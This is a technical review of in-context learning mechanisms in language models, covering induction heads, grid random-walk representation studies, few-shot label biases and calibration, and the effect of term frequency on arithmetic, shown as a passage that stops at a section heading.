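The transformers' loss stayed level, dropped sharply and levelled off again. During the drop, scores for previous-token and induction heads rose from near their random baselines to almost 1. Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the context length up to 1,024. Models failed to learn the task in some settings, but every model that solved it had high scores for both kinds of head. Recurrent networks and other designs without attention did much worse, even with 30 times as many training steps.

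The learned circuit was evidently not specific to Gaussian vectors, because its attention layers were also useful on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. Gonon and colleagues froze these layers, replaced the input and output layers, and trained only the new ones on Omniglot. The model reached 90 per cent accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train a model from scratch.

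### From artificial sequences to natural text

A sequence of 100 tokens from a three-token chain contains each transition about 11 times on average. In a prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, most pairs occur only once, so a model's prediction usually depends on how much weight it gives a single occurrence. Smoothing is probably more important in such prompts than in the chains, and exact in-context bigram counts are a poorer standard of comparison.

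Corpus statistics are also useful in natural text, so a model can combine them with counts from the prompt in many ways. Researchers can calculate how far a model's predictions diverge from any strategy they can write down, but they can't list every strategy a language model might use, so the closest one on their list may still not be the one the model uses.

The theory's predicted relation between sequence length and the time of the abrupt change in training held for plain gradient descent, but Edelman and colleagues say it does not capture the more sophisticated optimisers that large models normally use. They also leave open how far their findings extend to natural language. One way to find out would be to give Markov-chain prompts to Pythia's saved checkpoints and measure whether their predictions approach in-context unigrams before in-context bigrams.

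## Random walks on a grid of words

Researchers have also given Markov chains to language models trained on ordinary text and examined the models' activations as well as their predictions. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They took a random walk across the grid, moving at each step to the neighbour above, below, left or right. The prompt listed only the words visited, up to 1,400 of them, as in "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Llama-3.1-8B had to continue with a neighbour of the last word.

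Corpus statistics are little help in predicting the next word, because the words' positions on the grid are unrelated to their meanings. Accuracy in these experiments is the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours. A repetition prior that gave all 16 words equal probability would score only 18.8 per cent, whereas Llama scored about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 words.

Park and colleagues also averaged the activations for each word over its recent occurrences. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. When they plotted the 16 averages from a late layer along the first two directions, the words formed a recognisable 4 by 4 grid, although the prompt did not describe a grid.

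### The case for reorganised representations

Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this "allows the model to perform well" on the task. Part of their evidence was timing. They measured how well the activations fitted the grid by their Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word *i*, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, as it should if the model needs the grid to make good predictions. But the order would be the same if the two had a common cause and the energy simply responded sooner.

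They also considered what they called a memorization solution, in which the model copies a word's neighbours from earlier in the prompt. They assumed that this would work perfectly once the current word had appeared before. If each word is a random draw from *n* words, the probability that a given word has appeared among the first *l* is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

After 50 random draws from 16 words, a given word has a 96 per cent chance of having appeared at least once. In tests with 25 and 50 words, Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, and did not follow the curve for this probability or the one for at least two appearances. That rules out perfect recall after one or two examples, but not a much less reliable induction circuit. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) plots similar curves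 for other models, but only to show when copying becomes possible.

In a third experiment, Park and colleagues changed the last word's activations so that their first two principal components matched those of a different word. The model then put 55 per cent probability on the other word's neighbours, compared with 16 per cent with no change and 17 per cent with a random vector. These components clearly affect the predictions. However, each word has its own place on the grid, so its coordinates also identify it. If the change made the model treat "apple" as "sand", an induction circuit would produce the same result by predicting the words that had followed "sand".

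### Recalling pairs of words

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a post in the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, gives a simpler explanation. Every pair of consecutive words in the walk is a valid step, so if "bird" has followed "apple" once, predicting "bird" after the next "apple" always gives a valid step. Induction circuits make this prediction by repeating the word that came next earlier in the walk, which requires no information about the rest of the grid.

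The accuracy measure makes the task easier still, because a model gets full marks for putting all its probability on a single valid neighbour, without estimating how often each step occurs. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attend mostly to the latest successor of the current word, some to the first, and some to all of them equally, and any of these patterns would do well on this task.

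An even simpler rule is to always predict the word before the current one. The walk can always turn back, so this prediction is always valid and would score 100 per cent from the second word onwards. Llama's low accuracy early in the prompt shows that it doesn't start out with this rule, but the rule might contribute to its accuracy later. Testing on a grid with one-way steps would rule out this explanation.

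To test the induction account, Arditi ranked Llama's 1,024 attention heads by their attention patterns on repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero.

| Heads removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 90 |
| Random heads | about 85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 60 |
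| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 30 |

The random heads came from outside the top 32 of either kind. Unlike Crosbie and Shutova in their few-shot experiments, Arditi did not match them by layer, so the location of the heads may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

The ablations don't establish the stronger claim in Arditi's abstract that task performance is "fully explained" by induction circuits. Without the 32 induction heads, the model still scored about twice what the repetition prior would, and its accuracy kept rising as the prompt got longer. Weaker induction heads or something else could be responsible. Without the previous-token heads, accuracy levelled off, which makes sense if all the induction heads depend on them.

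This simpler explanation is still an in-context mechanism, since no count from the training data could supply the pairs. Arditi disputes the further claim that the model works out the grid from the pairs and then uses it to predict.

A task from *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) is better suited to detecting that step. Each place on the grid has several words, and the walk shows one of them at random. Two words can therefore be valid neighbours without having appeared side by side, so recalling pairs is not enough to find every valid next word.

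### Removing the heads and removing the grid

When Arditi removed the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell by more than half, but the grid remained visible in the principal components. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy and also disrupted the grid. The grid is therefore not sufficient for the task, and it depends much more on the previous-token heads than on the induction heads.

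Removing the induction heads reduces accuracy and leaves the grid in place, but this doesn't show that the model ignores the grid. The result would be the same if the induction heads were the components that used it. The reverse experiment, removing the grid and leaving the heads alone, is missing.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried this on the same model by erasing from the activations the three directions that best captured the grid across ten walks. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while erasing three random directions left it at 89.7. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads, which Ransome calls copy heads, reduced accuracy to 28 per cent. Erasing the grid directions as well reduced it to 20, close to the 18.8 expected by chance. Ransome concluded that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help, though not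 all of it.

The random directions are a weak control. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the variation in the activations, whereas Ransome chose the grid directions because the words differ most along them. Erasing the grid directions makes the words harder to tell apart, which would interfere with recalling pairs whether or not the grid arrangement mattered. A fairer comparison would erase directions along which the words differ just as much but do not form a grid.

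### How neighbour mixing draws a grid

The second half of Arditi's account explains the picture. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour of the current word, and previous-token heads mix it into the current word's activation. The average activation for "apple" over many occurrences therefore contains "apple" plus roughly equal amounts of each of its neighbours.

Arditi tested whether this is enough with a toy model that has no language in it. Each of the 16 places gets a vector $e_i$ of 4,096 random numbers, and one step of mixing adds the average of its neighbours' vectors:

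$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of place *i*. The principal components of the original vectors show a shapeless cloud, but after one step of mixing they show a clear 4 by 4 grid.

To see why, we can take one number from each of the 16 vectors and lay these numbers out on the grid. The result is a combination of smooth and abrupt patterns. These patterns are all about equally strong in random vectors, but mixing changes their relative strengths.

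| Pattern | Neighbours' average | Variance after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: −3, −1, 1, 3 from left to right | Similar to the place's own value | 3.1 times as large |
| Stripes: 1, −1, 1, −1 from left to right | Close to zero | 1.1 times as large |
| Checkerboard: 1 and −1 alternating in both directions | The exact opposite | Zero |

Mixing strengthens patterns that change little from one place to the next, because it adds the average of the neighbours' values to each place's own value. In the gradient, a place in the left column and second row has the value −3. Its neighbours have the values −3, −3 and −1, which average −2.33, so mixing takes it to −5.33. On the checkerboard, a place with the value 1 has only neighbours with the value −1, so mixing takes it to 0.

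Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variance. After mixing, the top two are close to the grid's left-to-right and top-to-bottom gradients. These give each word's column and row, so plotting one against the other reproduces the grid, possibly rotated. In the toy model, two typical directions account for about 13 per cent of the variance before mixing, and the top two account for about 37 per cent afterwards.

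Mixing also lowers the Dirichlet energy, because it makes neighbours more alike. One step reduces the energy of the random vectors, as a share of the squared distances between all pairs of words, from 0.20 to 0.11. Park and colleagues suggested that the model runs an internal process that searches for the right structure by minimising energy. They proved that if it did, and the words kept distinct activations, the first two principal components would be the smoothest patterns on the graph. Llama's components matched those patterns closely, with cosine similarities of about 0.95. But simple mixing favours nearly the same patterns, so neither the match nor the falling energy is good evidence of a search.

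Three other observations fit the mixing account.

- Arditi found that individual activations lie between the averages for the current and previous words. When "math" follows "plane", its activation tends to lie between those for "math" and "plane".
- When Ransome rearranged the same words on the grid, the grid appeared in almost unrelated directions. This makes sense if the directions depend on which words are mixed together.
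- When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled order around a ring, the usual weekly circle stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Mixing adds to the vectors that words already have, so it needn't erase an existing structure.

Arditi acknowledges that the toy model leaves a lot out. In a real model, an attention head can pass on only part of the previous word's activation, and later layers transform the result many times.

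### Why the grid appears late

Previous-token heads work from the start of a text, so mixing should produce the grid fairly quickly. But the grid becomes clear only after many words, and Arditi does not explain the delay. A longer prompt gives more occurrences to average over, but only up to 50 words, because Park and colleagues averaged over only the latest 50. Any sharpening after that must come from changes in the activations themselves.

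Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, propose a two-part theory. First, as the prompt gets longer, the activations for different occurrences of a word converge to a single vector, and the difference shrinks with the inverse square root of the position. Second, each layer mixes the words with their neighbours again, so abrupt patterns fade relative to smooth ones. A clear grid needs both a long enough context and enough layers. The theory also explains why the real grid looks squeezed at the edges: words near the centre occur more often and get more weight in the averages.

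Yang and colleagues assumed these attention patterns, though, and did not derive when or why they arise. The patterns cover more than 70 per cent of attention in Llama-3.1-8B. In their proof, the mixing heads spread their attention over all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours, whereas a previous-token head attends to one position. The theory therefore describes a broader kind of mixing than Arditi's, and explains the delay only if heads that mix this broadly produce much of the grid.

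### Whether models can use the grid

A representation is inert in a given context if researchers can decode it from the activations but the model doesn't use it in its response. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that grids learned from random walks are largely inert.

The first experiment varied where the walk appeared. When the walk began the model's own reply, four open models reliably continued it with a valid word. When it was in the user's message, several formatting tokens separated it from the answer and the models struggled, although their activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases. Pair recall would explain this difference, because in the second case the current token is a formatting token rather than the last word of the walk.

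Their second task can't be solved by recalling pairs from the walk. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "two places down", and the model had to apply it to a new word. Accuracy on the 4 by 4 grid was about 40 per cent, but even that may depend little on knowing the grid's layout. The rule has only eight possible pairs, which have no words in common, and the prompt showed six of them. Excluding those 12 words and the word in the question leaves three candidates, so a model that guessed among the remaining words would be right a third of the time.

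Some of the models scored above 75 per cent when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Leading reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, also did badly when they had to infer a grid from a walk.

Later in 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park, put complete solved examples before the question, each with its own walk and its own arrangement of words (*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*). Accuracy improved in all nine models they tested. In the three Qwen3 models they analysed most closely, probes recovered the grid equally well with or without the examples, but erasing it hurt performance more when the examples were there. They compared this with erasing unrelated directions while changing the activations by the same amount, a stricter control than Ransome's. They acknowledge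 that eliminating candidates also contributed to the improvement. Still, the model could come to rely partly on a grid that began as a by-product of mixing.

Other structures that form in context have clearer functions. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) examined a low-dimensional arrangement that forms when a model reads labelled examples. Removing it cut the share of induction heads that were more than 80 per cent accurate from 23 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Arditi also cites *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025), which showed that examples in a prompt can override a word's usual meaning and change how the model treats it.

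## Few-shot prompts: repeated tokens, label words and number frequency

A few-shot prompt for classifying film reviews might pair "Subpar acting" with "Negative" and "Beautiful film" with "Positive", then give a third review without a label. A language model may label the third review correctly without having learned the task from the examples. Removing induction heads lowers few-shot scores, so the model clearly gets information from the prompt, but this may be only which words are possible answers, which answer came last or which one came up most often. The model may also have been able to classify reviews before it was given the prompt.

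### Repeated tokens

A token becomes more likely each time it appears in a prompt. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt to LLaMA-7B, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Either an induction circuit or a repetition prior could produce this result.

Their next experiment helps to separate the two. They repeated sentences of random tokens 20 times, keeping two tokens constant and replacing the others with new random ones in every copy. The probability of the constant tokens rose from almost zero to about 0.4 when they were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, regardless of the distance. When they were separated, the token before each one kept changing, so matching the current token to earlier copies could not help predict them. The model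 must have relied on the earlier occurrences of the constant tokens themselves, or on their regular position in the sentence. The higher probability for adjacent tokens is consistent with induction adding to this effect.

Yan and colleagues trace the effect to the training data. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, they found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to come next. Part of this rise may be due to word frequency, because words that have already appeared ten times in a passage are mostly common ones, which would be likely to come next even if the text were in random order. Comparing each word's recurrence with its overall frequency would remove this problem.

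Repetition can help a model by showing it what an answer looks like. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and replaced the questions and options in the examples with random tokens. The model was still just as likely to answer with one of the letters A to D, but it became much less likely to do so when they changed the option letters and the word "Answer:" in the examples. The model therefore doesn't need to understand the examples to give an answer in the right form, though that answer may be wrong.

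The same effect can also push a model towards a particular answer. In another test, Yan and colleagues kept every example valid but rearranged the options so that the correct answer was always D.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy when the answer is D (%) | Accuracy when it is A, B or C (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Five with mixed answers | 59.5 | 64.4 | 63.2 |
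| Five with answer D | 77.2 | 58.1 | 62.8 |

Overall accuracy, which gives the four answers equal weight as the test did, barely differs between the two sets of examples, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would miss a large shift towards D. Even an irrelevant phrase can have this effect. When "Looking forward to your choice" or a similar phrase came before every D answer in the examples and before the final answer, accuracy rose on D questions and fell on the others. The difference was clear with one example but no longer significant with five.

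Yan and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that in-context learning is a combination of such reinforced connections rather than a mapping from inputs to labels. After five examples with the answer D, a model that relied only on repetition would have answered D every time, but the model they tested still got 58 per cent of the questions with other answers right. It evidently used the question too, though it may have learned the answer in training.

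### Repetition loops

Reinforcement can also trap a model in a loop. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated sentences to a 750-million-parameter transformer. The second time a sentence appeared, more than 90 per cent of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. Their probability kept rising with each copy before levelling off. Under greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its most probable token, the model may repeat a sentence once, which makes further repeats more likely.

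Whole sentences are very rarely repeated back to back in the model's training text (0.02 per cent), so the model can't have learned to loop by imitating many examples. More likely, it learned to copy names and phrases, which is useful in ordinary text, and applied the same rule to whole sentences. Xu and colleagues reduced the looping by training the model on artificially repeated sentences to lower a token's probability by a fixed factor at each repeat. The model did not get worse at predicting ordinary text, so it can copy where copying is useful without falling into loops.

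*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes repetition in the training text and copying circuits in the trained network as rival explanations of loops. The two are compatible. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form only when the training text contains enough reliable repeats, so repetition in the text could cause loops by leading the network to form copying circuits.

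Different mechanisms may produce the same loop. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia models continue them with greedy decoding. The output fell into a loop 82 per cent of the time. They then gave the model each looping phrase twice, without the preceding text. Pythia-1.4B's confidence was high from the start after the original text, but with the bare phrase it began low and rose as the repeats accumulated. Two attention heads favoured the loop in both cases, but took about two cycles longer to become fully active after the original text. Other heads contributed in only one case.

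The difference in initial confidence is partly a result of the experiment's design, because greedy decoding had selected the phrase as the most probable continuation of the original text. The comparison of heads is more informative, but it relies on a trained linear map for each head, so, like a probe, it can't show that the loop depends on any particular head.

### When more repetition lowers the probability

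Repeating a word more times in a prompt can make a model less likely to produce it. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a word up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose with repetition and then levelled off in all three models tested at that position. In a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", the probability usually rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it averaged 0.223 in a new sentence after three copies and 0.065 after 30.

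Wang reports a fall in all 13 models, but the main statistic almost guarantees this result. It measures the relative drop from each word's highest probability to its probability after 30 copies, which can't be negative because the 30-copy probability is one of the values that could be the highest. The average curves, which are better evidence, peaked and then fell in 12 of the 13 models, although the fall was slight in some.

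This result is difficult to explain with an in-context unigram, which would predict that the word's probability rises steadily as it takes up more of the prompt. But the models still show some repetition prior. In the four models where Wang replaced the copies with random words or 30 copies of a different word, the original word's probability was below 0.001, compared with 0.042 to 0.260 after 30 copies of the word itself. The word's general frequency explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in the size of the fall.

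An induction circuit would raise the repeated word's probability much more in the first position than in the second, because the word has often followed itself but has never followed "is". This could explain a smaller increase in the new sentence, but not a decrease, and Wang does not identify the cause. Labels in a few-shot prompt always appear in the same place, just after a marker such as "Sentiment:", so the rising curve probably describes their behavior better.

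### Three label biases

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the four labelled film reviews in a few-shot prompt could change the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 54.3 per cent, close to chance, to 93.4 per cent. They identified three biases, each resembling a simple statistic.

1. In majority-label bias, the model favours the label that occurs most often in the prompt, as an in-context unigram would. On a test of factual questions with four examples, 50.2 per cent of GPT-3's answers repeated an answer from the examples, although this was correct only 24.7 per cent of the time.
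2. In recency bias, the model favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 per cent of new reviews negative.
3. In common-token bias, the model favours words that are common in its training data, as a corpus unigram would. In a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a topic had a correlation of 0.67 with the frequency of the topic's name, which Zhao and colleagues measured in Google's book data, not in GPT-3's training text.

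Because of these biases, adding an example can lower accuracy. On the 14-topic test, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-3 fell from 36.0 per cent with no examples to 25.9 per cent with one, because the model often repeated that example's label.

### Calibration with an empty input

Zhao and colleagues corrected for the biases by measuring what the model predicts when there is nothing to classify. They kept the examples but replaced the new review with "N/A", then divided the model's probability for each label by its probability for that label after "N/A":

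$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{examples, review})}{p(y \mid \text{examples, N/A})}$$

The calibrated answer is the label with the higher score. With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8 per cent probability of being positive and 38.2 per cent of being negative. Suppose it then gives a real review 58 per cent for positive and 42 per cent for negative. The uncalibrated answer is positive, but after calibration positive scores 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and negative scores 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer is negative. The review seemed mildly positive only because the prompt biased the model towards that label. Calibration in effect raises the threshold for a positive answer from 50 to 61.8 per cent.

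In the experiments, they averaged the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker. With eight examples, calibration raised the smaller GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0 to 82.0 per cent. The 175-billion-parameter version already scored 95.6 per cent on the same task, and calibration made almost no difference. On news topics with four examples, however, calibration raised the large model's accuracy from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent.

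Calibration adds no information about the task, so the smaller model must already have been able to tell many positive reviews from negative ones. It scored near chance because its threshold was badly placed. Most of this ability did not come from the examples, since the calibrated model scored 71.4 per cent with no examples, about two-thirds of the way from chance to its score with eight.

No input is perfectly neutral, so the choice of empty input affects the result. In a test with one example, accuracy ranged from 69.1 per cent with "the" to 79.4 per cent with "the man", compared with 66.5 per cent without calibration. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later method that uses random words from the task's texts instead.

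Newer open models are still sensitive to labels. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested whether models could judge if one text follows from another, giving them a single labeled example. Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 did best on all three datasets when the example was labeled as one where the text does follow, while Mistral did best with other labels.

### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether wrong labels in few-shot examples hurt performance, as they should if a model learns the task from those examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. The experiments covered six models and 26 datasets, with two scoring methods for each model and usually 16 examples.

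Other changes lowered performance more. With the usual scoring method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points more than shuffling the real labels did. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most models. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for two models that take audio input. With the labels shuffled between recordings, the models still answered in the right format but seemed to take little else from the examples.

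The small drop in classification may be partly because the models already performed poorly. With the usual scoring method, three of them were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. The result also varied between models, and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

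Random labels can show that a model doesn't need correct input-label pairs, but not that it is unable to use them. They offer no consistent alternative to what the model learned in training, so relying on the ordinary meaning of "positive" is sensible. A better test uses labels that consistently conflict with their ordinary meaning, or labels with no relevant meaning.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

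With flipped labels, every positive review in the examples is labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Meaningless labels are words such as "foo" and "bar". The table shows the accuracy expected from three ideal strategies on a two-label task with balanced examples. Scores for flipped labels count the ordinary answer as correct, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero.

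| What the model uses | Correct labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Flipped labels (%) | Meaningless labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ordinary meaning of the labels | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| The pairs of texts and labels in the prompt | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Only which labels occur in the prompt | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used 16 examples of each label on up to seven tasks. Flipping all the labels reduced the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. It could only have fallen so far below 50 per cent by using the input-label pairs in the prompt. Small models barely changed their answers. Even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to chance, so it stopped following the labels' ordinary meanings without adopting the flipped ones.

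Results with "foo" and "bar" as labels supported the same conclusion. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels had no useful meaning. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but well above it with 540 billion.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks written as instructions, made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels but worse at following flipped ones. With flipped labels, standard PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31 per cent, while the tuned versions never fell below chance. Failure to follow flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn from examples, because it may be able to but give more weight to what the label words mean.

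Smaller models from later years fall between the two extremes. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on prompts with up to eight examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5 per cent on film reviews when the examples had correct labels and 47.4 per cent when the labels were flipped. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't override the meaning of their labels. But the flipped examples had a large effect, which kept growing as their number rose from one to eight. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples on two-label tasks.

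More examples may not remove the influence of the label words' ordinary meanings. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, even at the largest number of examples tested. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models as small as 1.3 billion parameters could learn flipped labels to some extent on tasks about the content of a text. Some of these were state-space models, which have no attention heads, so learning flipped labels does not require the attention-based induction circuit found in transformers.

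Following flipped labels also doesn't show that a model has inferred a general rule, because it could be copying the label of the most similar example. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) notes that nearby labelled examples can support classification without any language model.

### When all the examples have the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested repeated labels on six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained eight short descriptions labelled "cat" or "dog", followed by a description of a dog. With balanced labels, the models chose "dog" over "cat" 51 to 86 per cent of the time. When all eight labels were "cat", they chose "dog" at most 12 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B still chose "dog" 42 per cent of the time with seven "cat" labels, but never with eight.

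Replacing the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words had a similar effect. The models gave those five words a combined 42 to 67 per cent of the probability, and "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu argues that models treat the labels in a prompt as a complete list of possible answers. That fits both these results and the effect of repeated answer letters on MMLU. But the models' behaviour isn't necessarily a failure to infer the task, since another nonsense word is a reasonable guess after eight nonsense labels.

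Liu also used LogitLens on Llama-3.2-1B and found that its middle layers favoured "dog" almost every time, even though the final answer was "cat". This could mean that the model computed the right answer and later layers overrode it, or that the middle layers favour "dog" whatever the description. The accuracy measure can't distinguish these explanations because it counts only descriptions of dogs, but testing the same layers on descriptions of cats would.

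### Frequent and rare numbers

The frequency of the numbers in an arithmetic question can affect how well a model answers it. Arithmetic seems less open to these other shortcuts, because the answer usually isn't in the prompt and there are too many possible answers to guess. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J and two smaller models, all trained on The Pile, and could count every number in that dataset.

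1. They wrote questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50.
2. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the second numbers and five choices of examples.
3. They ranked the first numbers by frequency in The Pile and subtracted the average accuracy of the bottom tenth from that of the top tenth.

A harder version replaced the operation with "#", so the model had to infer from the examples whether to add or multiply. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy and the gap between frequent and rare numbers.

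| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples (%) | Gap, 2 examples (points) | Accuracy, 16 examples (%) | Gap, 16 examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Multiplication written as "#" | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |
| Addition written as "#" | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |

GPT-J multiplies far more accurately with frequent numbers than with rarer ones, even though the rarer ones typically occurred millions of times in The Pile. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well on 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points.

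They also take the growing gap in the "#" tasks as a sign that extra examples steer the model towards patterns in its training data. Some of that growth was possible only because accuracy rose. When average accuracy is 3.1 per cent, the most frequent tenth of numbers can't score above 31 per cent, so the gap can't exceed 31 points.

### What the correlation cannot settle

Razeghi and colleagues say explicitly that they make no causal claim, and several explanations fit their results.

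Frequent numbers may be easier to multiply. Small numbers and multiples of ten are common in text, and multiplying by 10 only requires adding a zero. This difference in difficulty could produce a large accuracy gap between frequent and rare numbers even in a model that had learned a general method. It would also help explain why the gap was much smaller for addition, where difficulty depends less on the numbers chosen. Comparing numbers of similar size partly controls for difficulty, but 24 still has more factors than 23 and appears in more of the multiplication tables that people learn.

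The model might instead have memorised particular calculations. In multiplication with two examples, the gap rose to 89.9 points when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number and the answer appeared close together in The Pile. Memorisation would explain this, but so would difficulty, since small numbers are easier to multiply and both they and their products are common.

Frequency could also affect how well the model represents a number. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that reads a number's value from its input embedding with almost perfect accuracy. The precision of the embeddings explained a large share of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic, and moving the embeddings closer to the pattern used by the probe reduced those errors. If rarer numbers have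 less precise embeddings, a model could use the same method for every number and still make more mistakes on the rare ones. The induction circuit may similarly make more mistakes when it copies rare words.

Tokenisation also complicates comparisons of numerical answers, because a tokenizer may split some numbers into several tokens and leave others whole. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) treats tokenisation and training frequency as separate influences that any such comparison has to control for.

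In one test in the 2022 study, the frequency gap disappeared when the model was given more examples. When GPT-J converted decades to years with two examples, its accuracy was 76.5 per cent, with a gap of 38.8 points between common and rare quantities. With eight examples, accuracy was 99.6 per cent and the gap was zero. The model only had to put a zero on the end of the number, and it evidently learned from the examples to do this for rare quantities as well as common ones, at least for a rule this simple.

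A controlled experiment would train models on the same text with the frequencies of selected numbers changed, then test whether accuracy on equally difficult problems followed frequency. The 77.6-point gap was measured on models from 2021, which are far weaker at arithmetic than current ones. There seems to be no equivalent measurement on a current model, although the recently released counts for the Dolma 3 corpus should make one easier.

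## Tasks in which two rules give the same answer

GPT-J's arithmetic scores were hard to interpret because frequent numbers also tend to be easier to multiply. Scores are even harder to interpret when two rules give the same answer to every question. Two studies from 2026 separate such rules, one by editing the input and the other by using questions on which the rules give different answers.

### Recency and rarity

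Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, built an artificial language in which the latest value of an attribute is always also its rarest. Each document is a series of statements that give a value to some attribute of some entity, followed by a question about one attribute. The right answer is its latest value. With ordinary words in place of the arbitrary symbols, a very short document might be:

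"Anna hat red. Ben coat grey. Anna hat red. Anna hat blue. Cara scarf green. Anna hat?"

A model could answer "blue" because it is the latest value for Anna's hat or because it is the rarest. In the training documents, the new value appears exactly once before the question and the old value usually appears several times. If the old value also appears only once, Liao and Liang break the tie in favour of the later value. Both rules therefore give the right answer on every training document, so a model has the same training loss whichever one it follows. Memorising facts doesn't help, because every document has new ones.

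### Swapping the counts

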